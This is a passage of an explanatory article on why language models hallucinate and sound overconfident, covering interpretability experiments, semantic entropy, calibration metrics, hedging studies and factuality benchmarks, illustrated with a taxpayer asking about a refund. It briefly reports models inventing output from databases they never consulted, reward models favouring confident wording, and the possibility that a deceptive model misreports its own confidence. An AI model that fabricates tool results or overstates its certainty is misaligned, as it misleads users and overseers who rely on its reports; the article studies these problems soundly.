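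The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined.

The researchers tested this explanation by strengthening or suppressing the features. On the Batkin question, strengthening the "known answer" features made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. On the Karpathy question, some of the same features were already weakly active. When the researchers suppressed them far enough, the "can't answer" features grew stronger and the model eventually declined to answer. The Karpathy test is especially informative because the model had made that error without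 any interference.

The result also helps to explain invented references. A model may lack the right title because of the limited capacity that Kalai and Vempala suggested, and it may output a false one instead of "I don't know" because the author's name is familiar.

Contrary to expectations, strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. The researchers also generally had to make changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to publish successful cases. The Karpathy example therefore shows that this kind of error occurs, but not that it accounts for most hallucinations.

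If familiar topics suppress the tendency to decline as familiar names do, a model asked about a tax refund might give a deposit date because it has learned so much about refunds in general. This is an extrapolation, since neither study tested questions about a private fact connected with a familiar institution.

The models in these interventions date from 2024, and the leading models of autumn 2026 may work differently. Lindsey and colleagues conjectured that more advanced models would develop more sophisticated ways of tracking their own knowledge.

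*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) studies models' answers rather than individual neurons or features. It compares a model's answer to a direct question with its response when first asked whether it knows the answer. In one example, a model correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous coal when asked directly, but said it did not know when first asked whether it did. In another, it answered the direct question by saying it did not know, then invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. After additional training, the responses in both examples were consistent. The examples show that a model's report about its knowledge can be wrong in either direction, but they do not identify the internal signal that the training changed.

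### Measuring disagreement between repeated answers

A model's uncertainty may also show in its answers when someone asks the same question several times. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to measure this uncertainty without looking inside the model. Software collects several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

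Suppose the taxpayer's chatbot answers the question "On what day was my refund deposited?" ten times, giving a date each time. The software first groups the answers by date, so "It arrived on March 4" and "The IRS deposited it on the 4th of March" count as the same answer. A group containing a share p of the answers then adds −p ln p to the entropy.

| Date in the answer | Number of answers | Share (p) | −p ln p |
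|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 4 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| 11 March | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 18 March | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 25 March | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The total is 1.28, about the same as for 3.6 equally likely dates. The entropy would be zero if all ten answers gave the same date, 0.33 if nine gave 4 March and one gave 11 March, and 2.30 if all ten gave different dates. A developer could choose a cut-off, such as 0.5, and have the chatbot withhold any answer above it. The taxpayer would then see no date in the case shown in the table.

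The answers must be grouped by meaning. If the ten answers all used different wording but agreed on 4 March, a program that compared only the wording would calculate an entropy of 2.30, wrongly suggesting that the model was very uncertain. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than measures based on the probabilities of individual tokens. Its practical drawback is that the model must answer each question several times.

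Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. The four deposit dates fit this description well, but a false claim learned from training text does not. If enough pages announced that the IRS was about to send the $1,390 payment, a model might repeat this in all ten answers. The entropy would be zero, the same as for ten correct replies that the chatbot could not see the taxpayer's account.

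Müller and colleagues make the same point about detectors of this kind, which find inconsistency and so miss a model that is consistently wrong, even if it is asked the question a hundred times. Repeated sampling would probably also miss an error as regular as the AI Overview's claim about the expired electric-car credit. Checking the answer against a current official page would catch it.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

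A model can also be certain of a wrong answer even when it can give the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues looked for such errors in openly available models with 7 billion to 27 billion parameters. They selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts. Then they asked the same questions in a different setting and kept the cases where the model answered wrongly.

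In one setting, a child asks for help with the tricky parts of a big school project. In the other, two students are taking a test, and the text includes deliberate spelling mistakes and a statement that guessing is better than not answering. Neither setting contains false information about the question.

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they picked the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Among the wrong answers to questions that the model had previously answered correctly, between 10 and 40 percent were above the threshold and so counted as certain.

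The researchers compared each model's confident errors in the two settings and found that the errors were not just random. With Llama and one set of trivia questions, 27 percent of the confident errors found in either setting occurred in both, compared with about 4 percent expected by chance. The largest model was no less prone to confident errors than a smaller one from the same family.

Post-training made the problem worse. About a fifth of wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5 in the pretrained version of the model Mistral, and at least 0.9 in the version trained to follow instructions. Kadavath and colleagues had also found poor calibration after preference training, but they could largely correct it by flattening all the model's probabilities by the same amount. This flattening lowers the probability of right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't obviously single out the confident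 errors.

Ivgi and colleagues suggest how a model's uncertainty could disappear from its output. Once the model has settled on inventing an answer, later stages of processing may raise the probability of particular words. The final probability would then be high even though the model had been uncertain earlier. They did not test this idea.

The main weakness of the study is its definition of knowledge. Six correct answers in one format show that a model can produce the right answer, but perhaps only in that format. The test with the two students also practically encourages the model to guess. The school-project setting is harder to dismiss, because people often explain their situation before they ask a chatbot a question. A taxpayer who describes her money worries before asking how long refunds take might get a worse answer than one who simply asks.

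Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested whether models had stored the right answers by altering the models' internal activity to steer them towards those answers. This should work only if the model has stored the answer. Steering removed at most 22 percent of the errors on questions that the model had shown it could answer, and less than 8 percent on the others. The difference supports the researchers' way of telling the two groups apart.

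They then sorted hallucinations by whether the model had the right answer and whether it was certain. They call a confident error made despite having the right answer "certainty misalignment", and these errors made up 9 to 43 percent of the cases they examined. Detectors built for these errors did only 1 to 5 percent better than general ones.

A model can also be certain of a wrong answer, sometimes because it has memorised a false claim, as it might with a widely copied rumour about a payment. Steering would not bring out the right answer in that case because the model never stored it, and semantic entropy would not detect the error because the model's answers would agree with each other. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests similarly do not distinguish the truth from what people say.

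### Belief and intent

In the Karpathy experiment, the features that led to the false answer were those for a known name and a known answer, so the model's internal state resembled its state when it really could answer. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that the model knew it was wrong and gave the answer anyway. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows. The model may just be guessing what it is likely to know from the names in the question.

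In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues call errors that conflict with a model's stored knowledge "dishonest" hallucinations. They mean only that the answer contradicts that knowledge, not that the model lied. Similarly, a student who gives the right date six times at home and the wrong one in an exam contradicts what she knows without lying.

None of the experiments above tested for an intent to mislead. Researchers could test for it by looking for an internal representation of what the user will believe, changing it, and seeing whether the model then gives a different date. The existing results don't rule out deception. Kadavath and colleagues warn that a model which had learned to deceive might also give false reports about its own confidence.

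The model may have no belief about the date of the taxpayer's deposit. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* interprets incompatible answers to one question as a sign that the model lacks a stable belief. On that reading, a model that names four different dates in ten attempts is not hiding the real one. It may still contain a signal that the date is unknown, but such signals do not reach the taxpayer by themselves, as Müller and colleagues note.

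## Experiments on confident wording and on the people who read it

A chatbot's sentence "The IRS deposited your refund on March 4" reads the same whether the model gave that date a probability of 95 percent or 30 percent.

Researchers measure a chatbot's confidence in three ways, which can give different results for the same answer. The computed probability is what the model assigns to its answer. The stated confidence is the figure it gives when asked how sure it is. The conveyed confidence is how likely a reader thinks the answer is to be right, judging by its ordinary wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a made-up multiple-choice question. The model chooses a wrong answer, to which it assigns a probability of 46 percent, but a reader who sees its explanation thinks the answer is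 95 percent likely to be right.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Software sorts the answers into bins by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |confidence − accuracy|

Here n is the number of answers in a bin, N is the total number of answers, and the sum is over all bins. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 tax questions and states its confidence each time.

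| Average stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.20 | 0.120 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 55% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The ECE is the total of the last column, 0.17. The chatbot is overconfident in the first two rows and slightly underconfident in the third, but the formula ignores the direction of the gap.

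A chatbot can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The chatbot in the table got 69 of the 100 questions right, so it would have had an ECE of zero if it had stated 69 percent confidence every time. Researchers therefore also report the AUC (area under the curve), which is how often a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This chatbot's AUC is about 0.58.

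### What preference training does to confidence

OpenAI's 2023 chart for GPT-4 showed that post-training can make a model's computed probabilities less well calibrated. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) mentions one possible cause, that training sharpens the probabilities. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent. If training in effect squares these and rescales them to add up to 100, the top option rises to 86 percent. The model still picks the same option and is right just as often, but it is much more confident. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected their own model by flattening the probabilities, which reverses the sharpening.

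Users don't see the probabilities a model computes, so Leng and colleagues studied the confidence models state. They tested two openly available models, each before and after preference training, on a set of commonsense questions and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each answer. The earlier versions gave a range of scores, while the later ones mostly gave high scores.

To find out why, they examined reward models, the programs that predict which answers raters will prefer. They made two copies of the same answer and added a random confidence score to each, between 7 and 10 for one copy and between 0 and 3 for the other. The two models they examined most closely, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even when the answer was poor. Training with such a reward model can therefore reward a chatbot for stating high confidence whether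 or not it is right.

Leng and colleagues' results on calibration are mixed, although they write that standard preference training made it worse. When Llama3-8B answered directly, without writing out its working, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose on two of six tests and fell on four. Mistral-7B's rose on five of the six, but by less than 0.02 each time. Some of the overconfidence existed before preference training. At that stage, Llama3-8B got 12 percent of a set of school mathematics problems right and had an ECE of 0.86, so it must have stated close to 100 percent confidence on almost every problem.

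They then changed the reward so that stating high confidence increased it for better-than-average answers and reduced it for worse ones. On the commonsense questions, Llama3-8B's calibration error (ECE) fell to 0.05, compared with 0.17 after standard preference training, and its accuracy stayed at about 77 percent. The model had learned to state lower confidence, which matched its overall accuracy better. Its confidence scores were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.58 under both methods.

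Taxpayers rarely ask a chatbot for a confidence score, so its ordinary wording matters more to them. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested how a reward model scores plain statements, statements with a strengthener (such as "definitely") and statements with a weakener (such as "I think"). Plain statements averaged 4.03 points, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86. The researchers also examined choices by human raters, who showed no preference for strengtheners but tended to reject answers with weakeners. These results help explain why a wrong answer reads like a right one, since both can take the form that scored highest, a plain statement such as "The IRS deposited your refund on March 4" with no expression of confidence.

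*The Polite Liar* (2025) goes further, arguing that raters reward confidence itself and that models therefore learn to produce whatever looks like knowledge. The low score for strengtheners such as "definitely" counts against the claim about raters. A reward model that penalises doubt is enough to produce unhedged statements, even if raters don't like strengtheners.

Evidence on newer models is less direct. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites 2025 work by Ulmer and colleagues, which found that models prioritize helpfulness and decisiveness and so use few hedges. It also cites an older study by Sree Harsha Tanneru and colleagues, in which models reported an average confidence of 94 percent regardless of the quality of their explanations. In Saturn's test of July 2026, widely used models rarely signalled doubt. None of this work compares a model before and after preference training.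 Outsiders can't make that comparison for a commercial chatbot unless the company releases the pretrained version.

Training on graded tasks may not correct the problem. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that a reward that depends only on whether the answer is correct is the same whatever confidence the model states. Such a reward neither encourages nor discourages overstated confidence.

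The paper also analyses rewards that do depend on stated confidence. One of them has an adjustable setting, and with that setting at 10, a model that has a chance p of being right and states a confidence of c earns on average

[(10p + 1) × ln(10c + 1) − 10c] / 16.4

A model with a 70 percent chance of being right gets the highest expected reward, 0.588, when it states 70 percent. Stating 90 percent lowers the reward by 0.013, and stating 50 percent lowers it by 0.018. Because overstating confidence reduces the reward less than understating it, a model that makes small errors may drift towards overconfidence.

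### What readers make of a plain answer

Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) reports that 40 percent of 4,000 people surveyed by the data company JD Power had used AI to help manage their finances in the previous three months. More than a third of those users said the advice had helped them make smarter decisions, and a similar share said the same of their bank's advice.

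Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people in the United States could judge a model's answers. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers compared participants' estimates with the probability the model had computed for each answer. In a further experiment, they had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and looked at cases where this wording matched the computed probability.

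| Model | Measure | Computed probability | Readers, ordinary explanation | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| PaLM 2 | AUC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | ECE | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | AUC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well.

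The readers' overestimates of accuracy are harder to interpret. The researchers chose questions so that the models' probabilities would range evenly from low to high, which made the set harder than usual. GPT-4o got 85 percent of a larger sample of trivia questions right but only 63 percent of those in the experiment. A reader who expected 85 percent would have been right about trivia in general but would have looked overconfident in the experiment. That expectation doesn't explain the low AUC, which depends on how readers ranked the answers.

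Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Across the three models, confidence rose with each increase in length. But the AUC, which measures how well readers told right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest. Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice* imagines a retiree, Suzy, who asks a chatbot when to claim Social Security and gets a calm answer with its reasoning laid out. The reasoning may have overlooked that her spouse is younger and in poor health. A longer explanation would probably have increased her trust without revealing the omission.

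Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound surer than the model's probabilities warrant. Preference training may favour long and convincing explanations. It may also be that once the model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it. They tested neither idea. They also instructed the model to explain the answer it had given, which may have contributed.

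The improvement from matched wording also needs some caution, because no participant used a chatbot that adjusted its wording. The researchers selected the suitable judgements afterwards, and chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average over all possible cut-offs was an ECE of 0.20 and an AUC of 0.65, a smaller gain but still an improvement on ordinary explanations.

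Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and 82 percent of the time they gave the model's answer. Matched wording improved their judgement of the model but did not make their own answers more accurate, because participants who correctly doubted the model usually had no better answer to give. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those questions.

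A reader's certainty is also a poor guide. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants guessed whether medical answers came from a doctor or an AI system, and were right about half the time. They felt about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. They were judging who wrote the answers, not whether the answers were true, so the result applies only indirectly to a reader checking a refund date.

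### "I'm not sure, but..."

Readers can act on a hedge if they can check other sources. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers that were attributed to a fictional search engine but taken from Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One of these groups saw only answers without hedges. For two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

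First-person hedges raised the share of correct final answers from 64 to 73 percent. With general hedges, the share was 68 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. People without AI did best, at 74 percent, though this reflects a search engine that was wrong half the time. The next table divides the results by whether the search engine was right, a breakdown the researchers treat as exploratory.

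| What participants saw | Correct final answers when the search engine was right | Correct final answers when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 78% | 65% |
| Plain answers only | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89% | 52% |
| General group, plain answers | 95% | 33% |
| General group, hedged answers | 83% | 48% |

The questions had only two possible answers, so everyone who was not correct in the last column had agreed with a wrong answer. Two thirds of people who saw only plain answers agreed with a wrong one, compared with just under half of those who saw a first-person hedge. In the first-person group, 34 percent reported searching the internet after a hedged answer and 23 percent after a plain one.

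The first-person group also did better on wrong answers that had no hedge, with 44 percent correct compared with 33 percent among people who never saw a hedge. Perhaps seeing doubt on some answers made them more careful with the rest. But the general group showed no improvement, so the difference may be due to chance.

First-person hedges lowered people's willingness to use the search engine again from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. A company that chooses wording by user satisfaction might therefore remove the hedges that protect its users. Microsoft, where most of the researchers worked, gives first-person hedges as an example in its design guidance, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire. It advises testing them with a system's actual users.

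No published study appears to have repeated this experiment with 2026 chatbots. The closest recent work is *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), in which people decided whether to accept an AI system's moves on a board. They accepted wrong moves 20.7 percentage points less often when the system hedged its descriptions than when it gave plain ones, a difference that was only just statistically significant. People who saw hedged descriptions without the board decided about as well as people who could see the board, although they rated the system as much less confident. The study supports the finding that hedges reduce reliance on errors, but its task was very different from looking up a medical or tax fact.

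### Showing which claim is doubtful

Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. Random hedges still helped because so many of the answers were wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when the search engine was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the search engine was wrong. If those figures held for other systems, random hedging would do more harm than good once fewer than about 26 percent of answers were wrong. For the general hedges, the break-even point would be about 43 percent. These figures are rough and come from an exploratory analysis, but they show why a fairly accurate chatbot needs to hedge the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

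When a chatbot hedges every sentence, the hedges don't help the reader find the false one. If an answer makes ten claims and one is false, adding "may" to all ten still leaves her with ten claims to check, and she might reasonably start to ignore the word. A disclaimer at the foot of the page doesn't help her either, because "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to the published waiting time for refunds and to an invented deposit date.

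Marking smaller pieces of text does not necessarily help either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, a 2026 experiment, compared ways of showing readers where a model was uncertain. People who saw marks on individual tokens agreed with the model more often and were more confident in their own answers than people who saw marks on the relations that the text described. The type of mark made no significant difference to how well people's confidence tracked whether the model was right. A single word is often too small to check, but a reader can check a claim such as "the IRS has sent your refund".

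Suppose the taxpayer filed electronically on February 12 and chose direct deposit. On March 9 she asks a chatbot without access to her records whether the IRS has deposited her refund. A bad answer might read:

> The IRS deposited your refund on March 4. Your bank is still processing it, and you will see the money by tomorrow.

Hedging everything would hardly improve it:

> The IRS may have deposited your refund around March 4. Your bank might still be processing it, and electronic refunds possibly take about three weeks.

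This version expresses the same doubt about a figure that the IRS publishes as about a date that the model made up. A better answer varies its certainty from claim to claim:

> I can't see IRS or bank records, so I don't know whether the IRS has deposited your refund. The IRS usually pays refunds on electronic returns within three weeks of filing. You filed on February 12, so the three weeks ended on March 5. Your bank may still be processing the payment, but I have no evidence of that. The IRS's Where's My Refund? tool will show whether the IRS has sent your refund. You will need your Social Security number, your filing status and the exact amount you expect. If the IRS has sent it, the money may take up to five days to appear in your account.

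The waiting time comes from the IRS, so the answer states it plainly, with "usually" because some refunds take longer. The March 5 date follows from the filing date by arithmetic, so it needs no hedge. The remark about the bank is a guess and is worded as one. The answer gives no deposit date because the chatbot has no information about one, and "around March 4" would suggest that it did.

The answer also leaves out the true and tempting statistic that nine in ten direct-deposit refunds went out within 21 days in the 2026 season. By March 9, the taxpayer has waited 25 days. If she has checked her account and found no refund, she is probably not among those nine in ten, and a chatbot would badly mislead her by saying there was a 90 percent chance she had been paid.

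The better answer is much longer than the bad one. This is a drawback because, in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, length alone made readers more confident. The better answer therefore begins with what the chatbot does not know.

Software could do some of this rewriting. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) matches hedging phrases to the confidence each conveys, then has a language model rewrite an answer to suit a target level. A group of language models estimated what each phrase conveys, so the estimates still need checking against human readers. The rewriting instruction sets one level of confidence for the whole response. To produce the refund answer above, a developer would first have to split the text into separate claims and obtain a reliable confidence for each.

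## Benchmarks and training experiments: how often models guess, and what reduces it

The leading models of autumn 2026 still give false answers to hard factual questions, and they differ widely in how often they guess when they lack the answer. Developers have tried to reduce guessing by giving models documents to consult, letting them reason for longer, and rewarding them for responding "I don't know". The results are hard to compare because testers use "hallucination rate" to mean several different fractions.

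### Several error rates for the same answers

Suppose three chatbots each answer the same 100 questions about tax deadlines, and every reply is right, wrong or "I don't know".

| | Bold chatbot | Cautious chatbot | Well-informed chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 | 90 |
| Wrong | 30 | 10 | 8 |
| "I don't know" | 10 | 40 | 2 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 30% | 10% | 8% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 33% | 17% | 8% |
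| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 75% | 20% | 80% |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a chatbot answers correctly, and the abstention rate is the share it declines to answer. The bold chatbot is more accurate than the cautious one, but it also gives three times as many false answers. A taxpayer who switched from the cautious chatbot to the bold one would get ten more correct deadlines per hundred questions, but also twenty more wrong ones.

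The last row gives the wrong answers as a share of all the questions that the chatbot failed to answer correctly, including those it declined. It measures how often a chatbot without the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining. The well-informed chatbot has the highest rate, although it gives the fewest wrong answers. Learning new facts can even raise the rate. If the cautious chatbot learned the answers to ten questions that it used to decline, it would still give ten wrong answers, but out of 40 questions instead of 50, so its rate would rise from 20 to 25 percent.

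A developer could therefore truthfully report 10, 17 or 20 percent for the cautious chatbot. If a rival got 12 percent of all questions wrong, its figure would look better than the cautious chatbot's 17 percent, even though the rival gave more false answers.

Error rates also depend on whether claims or responses are counted. AIgazine reports figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, which is the developer's own report on how the model performed in its tests. About 0.8 percent of the model's claims were wrong, but 5.8 percent of its responses contained at least one major error. A gap this large is unsurprising, because one response makes many claims. If each claim has a 0.8 percent chance of being false, independently of the others, a response with seven claims has a 5.5 percent chance of containing at least one false claim. A taxpayer reads the whole response, so the larger figure is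 closer to her risk.

### Scores on hard factual questions

The most detailed current scores come from AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as business, health and law. Only an expert would be likely to know the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right, "28.0" is wrong, and a reply that expresses uncertainty counts as not attempted.

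The models cannot search the web. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model marks the answers. The headline score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right.

On the AA-Omniscience benchmark, a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score zero. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, that score would have ranked fourth against the 36 models tested. Only three models scored above zero, and the best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 soon afterwards, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the 6,000-question version with 44, according to Artificial Analysis'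 *AA-Omniscience* page.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced that version with a set of 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and corrected others that were ambiguous or contained errors, so the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. On the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon comes first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent.

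Fable 5.1 scored 46 with an accuracy of 68 percent, so it must have answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 10 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 with a hallucination rate of 11 percent, which implies that it answered about 59 percent of the questions correctly and about 5 percent wrongly. Fable 5.1, the more accurate model, therefore gave more than four times as many false answers, like the bold chatbot in the table.

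Artificial Analysis's hallucination rates need the same care, because they use the denominator in the table's last row, the questions a model did not answer correctly. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had a rate of 26 percent in 2025. Fable 5.1's scores on the same version of the test in September 2026 imply a rate of about 73 percent, but both models gave wrong answers to between a fifth and a quarter of all questions. Fable 5.1 was right on 67 percent of questions and Haiku on only 16 percent, so Haiku had many more questions on which it could say that it did not know.

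Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, 4 percent. But it did not make the top three on the headline score, and since it gave so few wrong answers, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the old version, 1 percent, presumably because it declined to answer almost every question.

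None of these rates measures how often a chatbot misstates the usual wait for a refund, because the testers picked questions that models find hard. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has a similar limitation. Its Parametric test, which measures what a model has stored, uses questions that reflect the interests of many users and have answers in Wikipedia, but the developers kept only those that models still found hard. They also excluded facts that change over time unless the question gives a date, so the test would not include "Is there a new payment this month?"

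*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) contains 1,000 short factual questions and also tests models without tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest when the test appeared, ahead of GPT-5. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2 percent correctly, compared with about 46 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. These figures don't separate false answers from abstentions.

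The usual combined score for SimpleQA, F1, only partly corrects for this. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right. The bold chatbot in the table would score 63.2 percent and the cautious one 62.5 percent, so the bold one would rank slightly higher despite giving 20 more false answers.

Another result in the Anthropic summary is more relevant to the taxpayer's bank deposit. Anthropic gave its models requests that needed a capability they lacked. Earlier models often invented output from a database or another program, as though they had consulted it. Opus 4.6 avoided inventing things on 26.0 percent of these requests, and Mythos Preview on 84.8 percent. When a request referred to a missing attachment or contained an unfilled placeholder, Mythos Preview avoided inventing things 93.8 percent of the time. A chatbot that cannot see bank records faces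 a similar problem when someone asks whether her refund has arrived. At the 84.8 percent rate, it would still invent something about one time in seven. These figures come from the models' own developer.

### Reasoning, web search and curated evidence

*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes the clearest comparison of remedies. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 political claims that PolitiFact had checked over 18 years, and asked each model to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact had given.

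The researchers scored the models by macro F1, which averages a score for each of the six ratings. Each rating's score combines how often the model was right when it chose that rating with the share of claims deserving that rating that it found. Random guessing among six equally common ratings would score about 0.17, and a perfect model would score 1. Relying on stored knowledge alone, the models scored roughly between 0.1 and 0.3.

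Models that reasoned before answering gained only 0.06 on average, and some did slightly worse. Web search helped more, but unevenly. OpenAI's models improved moderately, while Google's had trouble finding useful information and rarely cited a relevant page. NewsGuard rated nearly 99 percent of the cited sources as generally credible, so unreliable sources were not the main problem. A model can still err when the credible pages it finds don't settle the claim, or when it misuses a page that does.

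The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the summaries most relevant to the claim. Scores rose by 233 percent on average, and the best setup reached 0.90, up from 0.27 without the summaries. They concluded that models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason over it.

That conclusion fits the experiment, but the database gave the models an unusual advantage. PolitiFact wrote the articles behind the summaries and also supplied the ratings that counted as correct. If a claim was already in the database, a model had to find and apply the verdict PolitiFact had reached. This is a realistic way to answer questions about rumours that fact-checkers have covered, such as the $1,390 payment. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how models would handle new rumours, and Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy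 Center warns that they might do worse on breaking news.

Curators also have to keep adding material, cover many topics and decide what to do when sources conflict or leave gaps. An open web search avoids most of that work, but its answers depend on whatever the search returns.

Jackson and colleagues argue that even with retrieval, a model needs some stored knowledge of a subject to search it efficiently, for instance to interpret an acronym in the question. They also suggest that a model with little stored knowledge may suit retrieval well if it can reliably detect what it lacks, since it would then look things up when needed.

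### How retrieval fails on tax questions

A tax chatbot has to find a page for the right year. The IRS cannot delete its old pages, because people file late returns and amend earlier ones. Caroline Bruckner, the tax professor who warned about expired deductions, told CBS News that the agency's website needs both what was true in 2020 and what was true in 2025. A question like "Can I claim the electric-car credit?" doesn't mention a year, so a search may return a page that was correct for 2024 but doesn't apply to the car the taxpayer is about to buy.

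Developers could set the search software to prefer recent pages, but this would make rumours more likely to appear. An article announcing a $1,390 deposit may be one day old, while the official page explaining who qualified for the last real payment may be several years old. A page's age is useful only if its publisher is also considered.

Searching only IRS and Treasury websites would exclude most of the false articles. But the agencies do not publicly deny every rumour, so the search may find nothing about the supposed payment. The chatbot then has to treat the lack of an official announcement as evidence against the payment, and say so, instead of relying on what it learned from rumour sites in pretraining. Outdated IRS pages would also remain in the results.

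A model can misread even a current official page, for example by taking the heading "No tax on overtime", which Julie Siegel warned about, literally. Suppose a worker earned $6,000 for overtime hours at one and a half times her usual rate. The deduction covers only the extra half, which is $2,000. A chatbot that took the heading literally would deduct the full $6,000, and it could cite the IRS as its source. At a tax rate of 12 percent, it would understate her tax by $480.

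A curated collection of tax pages would reduce these errors if its editors labelled each page with the tax year it covers and removed superseded advice. The gain may be much smaller than in the PolitiFact experiment, because completing a return also requires choosing the right rules and applying them to the taxpayer's figures. IRS guidance helped GPT-6 Astra only modestly in DAPLab's test of whole returns.

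### Why longer reasoning can make guessing worse

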